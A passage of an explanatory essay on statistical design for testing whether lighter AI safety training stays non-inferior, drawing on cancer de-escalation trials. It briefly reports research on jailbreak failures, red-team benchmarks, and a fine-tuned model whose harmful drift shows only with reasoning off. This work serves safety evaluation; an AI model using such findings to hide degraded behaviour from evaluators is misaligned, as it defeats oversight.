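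Medical researchers use the same method when each patient can have both tests. *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* describes a plan to compare ultrasound with MRI in 350 men, with a 5-point margin and an expected disagreement of 10%. By a rough calculation, using a separate group for each test would have required about 1,300 men per group.

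Two arms that start from the same base model will probably fail on many of the same prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 disguised harmful requests. The pattern of failures had a correlation of 0.98 between two copies of one base model, compared with 0.81 when the base models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The arms of a de-escalation trial will agree less than the identically trained copies did, because their safety training differs. A small pilot test can measure the disagreement, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) shows how to turn pilot results into a sample size.

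Using the same prompts also makes the results easier to check. With 790 prompts and 3% disagreement, the measured difference comes from about 24 prompts, so people can read both answers to each. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of how a cheaper way of running models affects safety, did this for two of its models, with two people labeling both answers to every prompt on which the judge's verdict had changed. This check finds the judge's false alarms but not the harmful answers it missed.

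Two sets of answers can differ because of noise alone. *SafeStart* reran unchanged models on 472 harmful prompts, with settings that should have given the same answers each time. The harmful compliance rate still moved by up to 2.75 points, more than a 2-point margin, because the chips don't repeat their calculations exactly. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore recommends comparing a model with itself before comparing it with anything else. If the two sets of answers differ by more than chance allows, something is wrong with the test.

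Asking each prompt several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but only up to a point. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), getting two answers per question instead of one cut the variance of a score by a third, and no number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, so the developer can reduce it only by adding questions. Miller advises against making a model's answers less random just to reduce noise, because this can also change the average score.

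### Prompts that resemble one another

Safety datasets often contain many versions of one request. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so ten versions tell the developer less than ten unrelated requests would. To allow for this, the developer multiplies the sample size by the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of versions of each request, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. $\rho$ is 0 if the versions behave like unrelated requests and 1 if they always give the same result. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the first example needs about 11,100 prompts instead of 2,020, made up of 1,110 requests with ten versions each. Even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the number of prompts by 3.4 when each request has 25 versions, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can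 and Cannot Prove*.

Very large test sets can therefore be less informative than they look. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 200 harmful requests into a benchmark of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. If results for versions of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the harmful prompts would measure the average failure rate no more precisely than 400 unrelated ones. The versions are still useful for finding weaknesses. Neuwinger and colleagues made prompts by filling in blanks in sentence templates, and they would have missed about half of the templates that could break a model if they had tried only one set of words in each.

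The same correction applies to tasks that a developer repeats. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents, ran a non-inferiority test with a preset margin of 0.10 in the agents' score, using 90 pairs of runs but only 15 different tasks. Four of the six versions failed because their intervals were wider than the margin, which the paper correctly describes as a lack of data, not evidence of harm. Two runs of the same setup had moved the score by 0.133 in opposite directions.

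Kaur points out that a red-team expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has completed one trial, not a hundred. A developer that wants to compare the arms statistically therefore needs several testers or teams who each start from scratch.

Developers should also state whether they are counting prompts or responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts could cause a failure, but not how often a user would see one.

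### Rare failures

Some harms are serious enough that even a small rise in the failure rate matters. If both arms fail 0.1% of the time and the margin is 0.05 percentage points, the basic formula gives about 84,000 prompts per arm. Using the same prompts for both arms might reduce this to about 31,500, if the arms disagree in the same proportion as before. Few developers could find that many distinct, realistic requests about a topic such as nerve agents.

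Current public benchmarks are far smaller. Kaur calculated how often eight of them would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, would detect it 18.7% of the time, and AdvBench, with 520, 22.6%. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts per arm to detect it 80% of the time, even with a 5% false-positive rate.

When a model gives no harmful answers, the developer can use the rule of three. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Seeing no failures in 520 prompts rules out a rate above about 0.57%, and seeing none in 2,100 rules out a rate above about 0.14%.

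For the 2.5% error rate used in the other examples, the 3 becomes 3.7. The heavier arm's failure rate can't be below zero, so an upper limit on the lighter arm's rate is also an upper limit on the protection lost. A lighter arm that gives no harmful answers across about 7,400 prompts therefore meets a margin of 0.05 percentage points, whatever the heavier arm's failure rate is.

This shortcut works only if the lighter arm almost never fails. An arm with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have less than one chance in 1,000 of completing 7,400 prompts without a failure. After a failure, the developer would need the full comparison with 84,000 prompts, or 31,500 with pairing.

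A clean result on a small test is weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur calculates that a model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts would have a 59% chance of giving none on the 520 AdvBench prompts. For the rarest and worst harms, the developer will have to rely on other evidence, such as skilled red-teaming, or keep the heavier training.

### Why each arm needs several training runs

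The calculations so far treat the two models as fixed and account only for variation in the choice of prompts. That is enough to tell whether one finished model is as safe as another, for instance when the developer plans to release that exact model, but not whether the lighter training method works in general. Another model trained the same way might be safer or less safe.

Krishnamachari calls the underlying mistake pseudoreplication. A researcher who simulates a computer network once and records a million data packets has one observation of how the network behaves, not a million. Similarly, testing one model on 10,000 prompts measures that model very precisely but gives little information about how much results could vary between training runs. Krishnamachari suggests ten runs as a practical minimum for computing experiments in general.

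Several studies have measured how much models vary when only chance differs between training runs:

| Study | What differed | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| *DACE* (2026) | Three runs each of two safety-training methods | Standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.6 points in harmful compliance on two tests |
| *Safety for Whom?* | Two runs of the same refusal training | Up to 2.3 points in unsafe answers and 8 points in over-refusal |
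| *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) | Five runs of ordinary fine-tuning | A harmfulness score between 0.73 and 0.82 in the most extreme case |
| Chang and colleagues | Pretraining run and order of safety-training examples | Typical error of 3.4 points when one model represents its pretraining data |

In the last study, comparing two sets of pretraining data with one model each gave the wrong order 23% of the time. The variation would probably be smaller in a de-escalation trial, because both arms would start from the same base model. That study's models were also small and the requests were hard, so the models failed far more often than a well-protected model would, and their failure rates could vary more by chance.

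A standard deviation of 1 point between runs is therefore a reasonable guess for planning. With $r$ runs per arm and a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% interval for the difference between the arms extends on either side by

$$t \cdot s\,\sqrt{2/r}$$

The multiplier $t$ replaces the usual 1.96. It is larger when there are few runs, because the developer has to estimate the variation from those same runs. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1 point and an unlimited number of prompts.

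| Training runs per arm | $t$ | Interval on either side of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 4.3 points |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 2.10 | 0.9 points |

With three runs per arm, the interval is 2.3 points either side however many prompts the developer uses, so even if the two arms had the same average, the upper limit would be above a 2-point margin. The lighter arm could pass only if, by chance, it looked better than the heavier one or the runs varied less than usual. The developer would need about seven runs per arm for 90% power, and slightly more with a realistic number of prompts.

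Each run of the lighter arm should use a new random sample of the safety examples, because the choice of examples can also affect the results. The over-refusal comparison needs several runs too, especially because over-refusal varied more than harmful compliance in *Safety for Whom?*.

Repeating only the safety training costs much less than repeating pretraining, but seven runs per arm may still be too many for a very large model. A developer that trains each version once can still run a useful trial, as long as it applies the result only to those two models and repeats the test for the next model. It should also repeat the red-teaming, because Chang and colleagues found that the most successful of 91 attack templates stayed the most successful in only 27% of comparisons between separate pretraining runs on the same data.

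### Three rules for replacing a model

The usual way to approve a new model is to test it for signs of harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows that this can fail badly. The paper compares three rules for deciding whether to replace an existing model with a new one, when the new model must not perform worse than the existing one by more than a set amount in any category of task.

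The table shows how often each rule would have led a developer to release a harmful upgrade, based on 20,000 simulations of each setup. The new model lost 2.2 points in one category, just over the 2-point margin, and gained 8 points in each of any other categories. Every category had 512 test examples.

| Rule | Release the new model if | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
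| Point estimate | The measured loss is within the margin | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | The data don't prove a loss beyond the margin | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | The data rule out a loss beyond the margin | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The "no detected harm" rule is lenient because noisy data rarely prove harm. Testing more categories makes it more lenient, because researchers who run many tests usually demand stronger evidence from each one to avoid false alarms. That is sensible when false alarms are the main worry, but here it makes real harm harder to detect.

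The simulated model was only just outside the margin, which is the hardest case to catch. But the "no detected harm" rule can also miss a large loss if the data are noisy enough. In another calculation from the same paper, the new model is 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. A developer would release this model 56% of the time under that rule, compared with less than 0.1% under the non-inferiority rule.

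Zhang, Wu and Qian also tried the non-inferiority rule on real data, with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained each network further, combined the old and new versions into a candidate, and required the candidate to lose no more than 3 points of accuracy on any digit. All the candidates failed, so the procedure kept the old network in all five runs. It kept the old network again when they changed the extra training in a way that raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%.

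The problem was having only 35 to 37 test examples per digit, which left an uncertainty of about 41 points. A candidate would have had to look about 38 points better than the old network, which was impossible because the old one was already about 95% accurate. Reducing the uncertainty to 3 points would have taken about 6,658 examples per digit.

That number is high partly because the test they chose is very cautious and doesn't use the fact that the two networks agree on most examples. A test based on their disagreements would need far fewer examples, though probably still hundreds per digit. Keeping the old network was the right decision with the data they had, although the new one may well have been better.

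### Why every category has to pass

A developer that sets separate margins for fraud, weapons and other harms should require the lighter arm to meet all of them. Each test can then use a 2.5% error rate, with no correction for running several tests. If the lighter arm is unacceptable on fraud, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the fraud test, and having to pass the other tests too can't raise its chance of passing the trial.

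Requiring the model to pass in every category lowers the test's power, because a good model is more likely to fail at least one by chance. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a new model that was slightly better than the old one in every category. With 512 examples per category, it passed 96% of the time with one category, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 examples per category, it passed almost every time.

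In the example with 4% harmful compliance and a 2-point margin, 2,020 prompts per arm give 90% power for one category. With ten categories of that size and independent results, the chance of passing all ten falls to about 35%. Restoring it to 90% would take about 3,500 prompts per arm in each category, or 35,000 per arm in total. The developer should therefore choose a few categories that differ in how much harm they could do, instead of making every topic its own category.

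Requiring a pass on the over-refusal test also lowers the overall power. If the protection test and the over-refusal test each have 90% power and their results are independent, the chance of passing both is 81%.

A category can also be a way of using the model. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model seemed no different from one trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If customers can switch reasoning off, the developer should test both settings and require the lighter arm to pass in each.

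### Choosing among several lighter versions

A developer may train several lighter versions and hope to release whichever one passes. Each version that is slightly too unsafe has a small chance of passing by luck, and with enough versions, one probably will. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 candidate models that were all just outside the margin. Each had a roughly 3.6% chance of passing, but at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. The candidates' results were independent, so the risk would be lower for versions of one model that tend to pass or fail together.

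The simplest remedy is to use one set of prompts to choose the best candidate and a fresh set to test it. The developer can try as many candidates as it likes on the first set, because it tests only one on the second. If it wants to test several, it can divide the allowed error rate by the number of candidates. This reduced harmful releases in the simulation from 97.5% to 3.0%, but it makes each test harder to pass.

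A better way to find the lowest safe amount of training is to test the candidates in a fixed order, starting with the version closest to the heavier arm and working down, and stop at the first failure. Each test can use the full 2.5% error rate, because an unacceptable version can pass only if the first unacceptable version in the order also passes.

The experiment by Li and colleagues with 600 to 1,800 safety examples illustrates the difference, although it had only one model for each amount. With a margin of 1 point, a developer would work down from 1,600 examples to 1,000 and stop when the version with 800 failed. If the developer instead divided the error rate among all six lighter versions, the one with 1,000 examples would narrowly fail, and the lightest acceptable version would have 1,200.

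### Fixing the analysis in advance

Developers can also unintentionally keep trying analyses until the lighter arm passes. If it narrowly fails, someone may suggest using a different judge, leaving out a group of odd prompts or collecting a few hundred more. Each change may be reasonable, but making changes only after a failure gives the lighter arm extra chances to pass. Checking the results five times as the data come in, and stopping as soon as the lighter arm passes, raises the chance of wrongly passing an arm at the margin from 2.5% to about 7%.

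The developer should therefore write down the analysis plan before either arm answers a test prompt. The plan should specify the main outcomes, the margins, the categories, the judge, the number of prompts and training runs, and the order of any candidates. It should also specify how to handle answers that the judge can't score, because counting them as safe would favour the arm that produces more of them.

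AI researchers can specify a test in advance without much difficulty. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026), a study of models trained to be less safe, fixed its hypotheses and its definition of a negative result before the models were trained. The researchers added hypotheses about harmful compliance later, but before they measured it. One of these hypotheses was that harmful compliance would rise by at least 10 percentage points.

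If the lighter arm fails, the developer can change the training and test again, but should use new prompts to avoid adjusting the model to suit the test. Zhang, Wu and Qian also warn that acceptable losses can add up over several releases. If each new version is 1.5 points worse than the one before, each stays within a 2-point margin of its predecessor, but the fourth is 6 points worse than the original. The developer can prevent this by comparing every new version with the same original heavier arm.

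## Alternatives to the non-inferiority trial

A non-inferiority trial puts the burden of proof on the lighter option, even if the heavier one became standard without a comparable test. Some cancer researchers think this is unfair and would shift the burden to the heavier treatment. Others would leave it on the lighter one and use designs that need fewer patients or test several lighter options at once.

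### The case against requiring non-inferiority

In *Limitations of Non-Inferiority Designs and Pragmatic Trials as Alternatives*, Phillips (2026) gives this advice on non-inferiority trials: "Avoid at all costs, except when necessary!" He argues that patients want a better treatment, not one that is slightly worse, and that the main outcome rarely includes the benefits that justify a lighter treatment. In practice, the non-inferiority margin is the largest loss that funders, reviewers and regulators will accept. He also cites a 2007 *Lancet* article by Garattini and Bertele, who called for a ban on non-inferiority trials because they considered them unethical.

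The statistician Johan Verbeeck, who spoke in the same session as Phillips, summarised a 2024 paper in *The Lancet Oncology* by Tannock and colleagues. They object that researchers keep trials affordable by choosing wide margins, which are often wider than the whole benefit the standard treatment showed when it was first tested.

A strict non-inferiority margin requires a very large trial. *The Rethinking Clinical Trials (REaCT) Program*, a paper on a research programme that compares existing cancer treatments, says a non-inferiority trial needs four to five times as many patients as the trial that first got the drug approved. Most of the increase comes from the usual rule of preserving half the drug's benefit, because halving the difference a trial must detect quadruples the sample it needs.

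However, researchers may choose a superiority design because it is easier. *Trials evaluating drug discontinuation*, a review of trials in which patients stopped taking a drug, found 18 that used a superiority design to study whether patients lost the drug's benefit. In some of the trials it reviewed, a non-inferiority design might have suited the question better but would have needed more patients.

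Writing about colon cancer, Olivier and Prasad point out in *Molecular testing to deliver personalized chemotherapy recommendations* that if the standard treatment doesn't work, a trial comparing it with less treatment is certain to succeed, and doctors learn nothing from it. They would limit de-escalation trials to treatments with an agreed benefit, or add a third group that gets even less treatment. The published reply, *Re: Molecular testing to deliver personalised chemotherapy recommendations*, objects that the first option would exclude treatments with a marginal benefit, where overtreatment is most likely. Both points are sound, and the third group addresses both. A developer can easily add one by testing a version of the model with no safety training.

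### SONIA and the reversed question

In a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *Why De-Escalation Trials Can Be Designed as Superiority Instead of Non-Inferiority*, the oncologist Bishal Gyawali proposes testing whether the standard treatment is better than a lower dose or shorter course. He says this allows smaller, faster and cheaper trials. If a trial doesn't show that the heavier treatment is better, doctors should use the lighter one. A colleague, summarizing the idea in OncoDaily's *Flipping the Script on De-escalation Trials in Oncology*, writes that the burden of proof should lie on "more" treatment.

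One of Gyawali's examples is SONIA, a Dutch trial of 1,050 patients with advanced breast cancer. It tested when to add a CDK4/6 inhibitor, a drug that slows cell division, to hormone therapy. One group took it with their first hormone treatment, and the other took it with their second, after the cancer had progressed. The main outcome was the time until the cancer progressed on the second treatment or the patient died.

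| Outcome | Early use | Delayed use | Hazard ratio, early against delayed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome, first report | 31.0 months | 26.8 months | 0.87 (0.74 to 1.03) |
| Main outcome, longer follow-up | 31.9 months | 26.7 months | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.94) |
| Overall survival | 47.9 months | 48.1 months | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.07) |
| Severe side effects (events) | 3,400 | 2,242 | – |

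The first report, *Early versus deferred use of CDK4/6 inhibitors in advanced breast cancer* (2024), found no significant advantage for early use, so delayed use would have become the default under Gyawali's rule. With longer follow-up, the estimate hardly changed, but the advantage became significant because there was more data.

The survival results still support Gyawali's reading. Wortelboer, Van Ommen-Nijhof and colleagues, in *Overall survival with first versus second-line use of CDK4/6 inhibitors*, found no significant or clinically meaningful difference in survival. *Overall Survival With First-Line vs Second-Line CDK4/6 Inhibitor Use* reports that delayed use caused about a third fewer severe side effects. But Ke, Xie and Zhou (2026), in *The SONIA trial*, warn that the trial wasn't designed to show equal survival. The interval allows for a death rate up to 23% lower with early use,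 which means that delaying the drug could raise the death rate by as much as 30%.

The average may also hide a group that needs the heavier treatment. Among 145 premenopausal patients, early use seemed to cut the death rate by nearly half. Ke and colleagues treat this as a lead for further research, because the comparison was unplanned and the two groups differed in how far the cancer had spread to internal organs.

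### Reversing the burden for safety training

For safety training, the reversed trial starts from the assumption that the heavier training adds no protection:

$$H_0: p_L - p_H \le 0 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: p_L - p_H > 0$$

The developer keeps the heavier training only if the lower confidence limit for the difference is above zero. This rule is nearly the same as the "no detected harm" rule, which approved most of the harmful upgrades in Zhang, Wu and Qian's simulations.

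The table compares the main mistake in each design, using rough calculations. The heavier arm gives harmful help in 4% of cases. In the middle column, the lighter arm's true rate is 6%, so the heavier training is useful. In the last column, both rates are 4% and the non-inferiority margin is 2 percentage points.

| Prompts per arm | Reversed trial: chance of dropping useful training | Non-inferiority trial: chance of keeping useless training |
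|---|---|---|
| 200 | 85% | 83% |
| 500 | 69% | 64% |
| 2,000 | 17% | 10% |
| 5,000 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

With 200 prompts, the result depends almost entirely on which design is used. The reversed trial will probably lead to dropping the heavier training, and the non-inferiority trial will probably lead to keeping it, whether or not it is needed. An inaccurate judge model makes the reversed trial worse, because it usually shrinks the measured difference and makes the heavier training look useless.

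The table also shows that reversing the question doesn't by itself reduce the number of prompts needed. Both designs need a few thousand prompts to reliably detect or rule out a 2-point difference. Phillips compares the two calculations and shows that each depends on a difference the researchers choose. A superiority trial is smaller only if they look for a larger difference, which raises the risk of missing a smaller one. A developer using the reversed design must therefore still decide how much lost protection matters, just as they would when choosing a margin.

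The reversal makes most sense for additions that nobody has shown to work. If a team wants to add 800 safety examples to a model's training, it is reasonable to ask for evidence that they reduce harmful answers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, adding the last 800 examples reduced harmful answers by only six in 2,000, a difference that could easily have been chance. Under a reversed trial, the team would leave those examples out, whereas under a non-inferiority trial with a margin of half a percentage point, it would keep them even though no test had shown that they work.

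Where the burden of proof should fall also depends on the harm. If a lighter model sometimes writes a crude insult that a user asked for, the damage is small and the developer can restore the training later. In that case, the developer should have to show that the heavier training's benefits justify its side effects. Fraud and weapons harm other people, and restoring the training won't undo that harm, so the burden should fall on the lighter version, even if nobody tested the heavier training properly when it was introduced.

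Critics can fairly say that this arrangement lets untested safety measures accumulate in the most sensitive areas. The developer can prevent this by testing new measures before adopting them, when no one yet depends on them. For measures already in place, the developer can run a trial large enough to make both mistakes in the table unlikely.

### Changing the outcome so that the lighter option can win

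Another way to avoid a margin, Phillips suggests, is to measure something that the lighter treatment should improve overall. His example is BLISTER, a trial in bullous pemphigoid, which is a blistering skin disease that mainly affects older people. The standard steroid, prednisolone, controls the blisters very well but has serious long-term side effects and increases deaths. The antibiotic doxycycline is probably less effective but much safer. The investigators counted blisters after six weeks and found doxycycline non-inferior.

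He would instead compare two complete strategies. One group would start on doxycycline and switch to prednisolone if it failed, while the other would start on prednisolone. The outcome would be survival without blisters after a year. Because that outcome includes deaths, the gentler strategy could prove superior.

A similar trial of safety training would measure total harm among people offered each version of a model. The lighter version could lead to less harm if the heavier one refuses so many harmless requests that users switch to models with hardly any protection. But a developer can't see what people do after they leave, and serious harm is too rare to measure in a trial of reasonable size. The idea is useful mainly as a reminder that users may take a refused request elsewhere.

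### Testing several amounts and fitting a curve

A two-arm trial tests only one lighter option. If that option fails, a slightly heavier one might have passed, and if it passes, an even lighter one might have been enough. REFINE-Lung, a British lung cancer trial, deals with this by testing four lighter schedules at once.

*REFINE-Lung implements a novel multi-arm randomised trial design* (Ghorani, Quartagno and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of longer gaps between doses of pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy drug that costs about £90,000 a year at British list prices. Patients in the standard group receive it every 6 weeks. Early studies found that a single dose was still attached to its target on immune cells after 140 days, which suggests that longer gaps might be safe. The planned sample is 1,750 patients whose cancer has not progressed after six months of treatment.

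1. The first patients get the drug every 6 or every 12 weeks. If the 12-week group does significantly worse on an early check, the trial goes no further.
2. Otherwise, groups with gaps of 9, 15 and 18 weeks open as well.
3. The researchers fit a smooth curve to two-year survival across all five schedules.
4. They choose the longest gap for which the curve rules out an unacceptable loss. Survival must be at least 0.88 times that of the 6-week group, even at the lower end of the confidence interval. If 65% of the 6-week group survive two years, the limit is about 57%.

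Patients whose cancer progresses on a longer gap can return to the 6-week schedule.

The curve uses information from every group to estimate the result for each one. Ghorani and colleagues calculate that 1,550 patients, before allowing for dropouts, give 80% power to show that the 18-week schedule is non-inferior if all the schedules work equally well. They compare their total of 1,750 with 1,660 for an ordinary two-arm trial, but this understates how many extra patients the design needs, because the two-arm figure assumes 90% power and a stricter error rate. With the same assumptions as REFINE-Lung, a two-arm trial would need only about 980 patients. The extra patients are still worthwhile, since four separate two-arm trials would need about 3,900.

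The method suits safety training well because a developer can train models on several amounts of safety data, and doesn't need a cautious first stage if none of the models is released. The table gives an invented example with a margin of 1 point.

| Share of the full safety data | Protection lost on the fitted curve (points) | Upper confidence limit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
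| 60% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Of the four amounts tested, only 80% meets the margin. But the curve's upper limit passes 1 point at about 64%, so the developer could train a new model on that amount and test it with fresh prompts. Publishing the whole curve would also let a customer with a stricter margin find a suitable amount. Ghorani and colleagues found in simulations that at least five arms were needed to fit the likely curve shapes and that more than seven added little.

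A developer who fits a curve still needs repeated training runs. If the relationship is a straight line and the developer trains the same number of models at each of five amounts of safety training, the curve makes the comparison between the lightest and heaviest only about a tenth more precise. The main advantage of the curve is that it also estimates the effect of the amounts in between.

A smooth curve can also be wrong. Suzanne Dufault, who spoke in the same session as Phillips, reported simulations of tuberculosis treatment in which fitted curves found the shortest effective course much more accurately than standard comparisons did. According to the discussion slides, however, the method depends on the assumed shape of the curve and may fail if there is a sharp threshold. Safety training could easily have such a threshold. If a model learns to recognise a dangerous chemical from a handful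 of examples, removing those examples may collapse protection on that topic, even if a curve averaged over all topics slopes gently. The developer should fit a separate curve for each serious type of harm and also look at the individual results.

### Comparing outcomes in order of importance

Net treatment benefit combines protection and side effects in one superiority test. Researchers rank the outcomes by importance, then compare every patient in one group with every patient in the other, starting with the top outcome. If one patient did better, that patient's treatment wins the comparison. If they did equally well, the researchers compare them on the next outcome. The net benefit is the share of comparisons that the new treatment wins minus the share it loses.

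The SHAPERS trial, which began enrolling in June 2024, compares a short course of radiotherapy with a longer programme of treatment before surgery in rectal cancer patients over 70. Its outcomes include survival, cancer progression, nerve damage and severe side effects, according to *Rethinking Oncology Trials With a Statistical Methodology That Puts Patients First* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2025). The article is enthusiastic about the method, but its author designs trials for the company One2Treat and so is not neutral.

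Verbeeck's slides describe a plan to test a lower dose of a leukaemia drug, which ranks disease-free survival first and four kinds of severe side effect below it. The design needs about 310 patients for 80% power, compared with about 750 for a non-inferiority trial.

To use this for safety training, a developer could rank protection above over-refusal. Suppose each comparison covers one harmful and one harmless prompt from each arm. The heavier arm gives harmful help in 3% of cases and refuses 12% of harmless requests. The lighter arm gives harmful help in 5% and refuses 7%. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the expected results are:

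| Outcome | Lighter arm wins | Heavier arm wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | 28.5 | 48.5 | 923 |
| Over-refusal, if protection is tied | 103 | 57 | 763 |

The lighter arm wins about 26 more comparisons than it loses, a net benefit of 2.6 points. It wins overall even though it gives harmful help two-thirds more often and protection ranks first. Harmful answers are rare, so 92% of the comparisons tie on protection and over-refusal decides them. In symbols, with $t$ as the share of ties on protection and $c_H$ and $c_L$ as the over-refusal rates,

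$$\text{net benefit} = (p_H - p_L) + t\,(c_H - c_L)$$

When $t$ is close to 1, the method gives a one-point loss of protection about the same weight as a one-point rise in over-refusal. This weighting is the same for insults and nerve agents, whereas a margin based on consequences can differ between them.

The sample is smaller for the same reason. Much of the evidence comes from side effects, so a trial of 310 patients can succeed without ruling out a substantial loss of survival. Ghorani and colleagues mention critics of a related design, who object that merging a clinical outcome with the length of treatment can hide important differences in the clinical outcome. To address this, Verbeeck repeats the analysis with the outcomes in every possible order, and in the leukaemia example the lower dose came out ahead each time. This check is useful, but in the AI example the lighter arm would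 win in either order.

A developer should first require that a version's protection be non-inferior, and use net benefit only to compare the advantages of versions that pass. Net benefit suits dual-use requests better, because one answer can be both unsafe and helpful. Reviewers can compare the two arms' answers to the same request, choose the safer one, and consider helpfulness only if both are equally safe.

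### Testing against a fixed ceiling

In some trials, everyone gets the lighter treatment, and the researchers check whether the failure rate stays below a limit set in advance. Many breast cancer studies use this approach. In McCrorie and colleagues' review, the median limit was 4.5% among the non-randomised studies that reported one for recurrence near the original tumour.

A trial with no second group can be much smaller. *A single-arm study design with non-inferiority and superiority time-to-event endpoints* (2023), by employees of a trial company that also funded the work, gives a breast cancer example. With standard treatment, 95% of patients are free of distant spread after five years, and researchers would accept 92%. A single-arm study needs 34 events (cases of distant spread or death) and 748 patients, while a randomised trial would need 135 events and about 3,000 patients. The randomised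 trial needs roughly four times as many because it compares two uncertain results, so each group must be twice as large, and there are two groups.

In safety training, the ceiling would be an absolute limit $C$ on harmful compliance:

$$H_0: p_L \ge C \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: p_L < C$$

If the ceiling is 1% and the lighter arm's true rate is 0.5%, the developer needs roughly 3,300 prompts for 90% power to show that the rate is below the ceiling. A fixed ceiling suits harms that need an absolute limit, such as help with weapons. A comparison between arms can't enforce such a limit, because a lighter arm at 5% may be non-inferior to a heavier arm at 4.5% even when both are far too dangerous.

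But meeting the ceiling doesn't show that the lighter training protects as well as the heavier training. A lighter arm at 0.5% meets the 1% ceiling even if the heavier arm's rate is 0.05%. The result also depends heavily on how hard the prompts are. Doctors have a similar problem when patients in a new study are healthier than those in the studies used to set the limit. They accept it because some cancers are too rare for a randomised trial. A developer can usually test the heavier arm on the same prompts for little extra money, so it should use the ceiling in addition to comparing the two arms.

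*An efficient single-arm Bayesian adaptive trial algorithm to evaluate de-intensified oncologic treatment* (Zhong, Baskurt et al., 2025) describes a method that reduces the sample further by starting with an estimate based on patients from earlier studies. The method updates this estimate as each new group's results arrive, and the trial can stop early once the probability that survival is above the threshold is high enough. The paper applies the method to a trial in children with Hodgkin lymphoma, where relapses are rare and few patients are eligible each year.

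Past results are riskier evidence for AI models. Suppose an earlier model gave 2 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, and the developer gives this result as much weight as new data. The lighter arm then gives 12 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts. Its measured rate is 1.2%, above the 1% ceiling, but combining the two results gives a probability of about 93% that the true rate is below the ceiling. The earlier model had different training and faced older attacks, so its results shouldn't outweigh a bad new result.

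### Judging the observed difference alone

The simplest way to shrink a trial is to ignore the confidence interval. In *Sample Size Calculation in Dose Optimization Trials Using the Margin of Practical Non‐Inferiority*, Dehbi, Devlins and colleagues (2025) would accept a lower dose if the observed loss is within a margin and other outcomes chosen in advance, such as side effects and quality of life, support it.

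Dehbi and colleagues use the prostate cancer drug cabazitaxel as their example. At the approved dose, patients survived a median of 15.1 months, compared with 12.7 on an older drug. The PROSELICA trial later tested a lower dose. Dehbi and colleagues calculate that 600 patients would have been enough with a margin of 1.5 months, about half as many as PROSELICA had. Median survival in PROSELICA was 1.1 months shorter on the lower dose, so that dose would have met this margin. It also passed the trial's conventional non-inferiority test, although the other outcomes favoured the approved dose overall.

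The drawback is a much higher risk of approving a bad option. A lower dose no better than the older drug would have about a 20% chance of meeting the margin in a trial of 600 patients. A dose whose true loss equals the margin would meet it about half the time, compared with 2.5% of the time in a standard non-inferiority trial. The 1.5-month margin is also more than 60% of the drug's original benefit, although the paper suggests starting with 25% or 33%.

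Favorable results on other outcomes don't solve this problem. A lower dose will often have milder side effects whether or not it works, and a model with lighter safety training may refuse fewer harmless requests for the same reason that it helps with more harmful ones. A developer can easily test more prompts, so it has little reason to accept so much uncertainty in a final decision. The rule is more useful earlier, when a developer has trained several lighter versions once each and wants to choose one for a full non-inferiority trial.

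## Lightening safeguards in stages and for low-risk uses

A developer can vary its safeguards (safety training, filters and access controls) by topic and by user, lightening them only where a failure would do little damage and starting with a small share of users.

### Low-risk patients and low-risk requests

Doctors usually try lighter treatment on patients whose cancer is unlikely to return, because these patients give up the least benefit. Suppose a drug prevents a third of relapses. It lowers a 30% risk of relapse by 10 percentage points and a 3% risk by only 1, but patients at either risk face the same side effects. TAILORx used a gene test to select low-risk patients.

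Less treatment can be unsafe even for low-risk patients. De-ESCALaTE HPV enrolled only low-risk patients, and those given the gentler drug still had worse survival. Enrolling only such patients limits the harm if the lighter treatment turns out to be worse, but a trial is still needed to find out whether it is.

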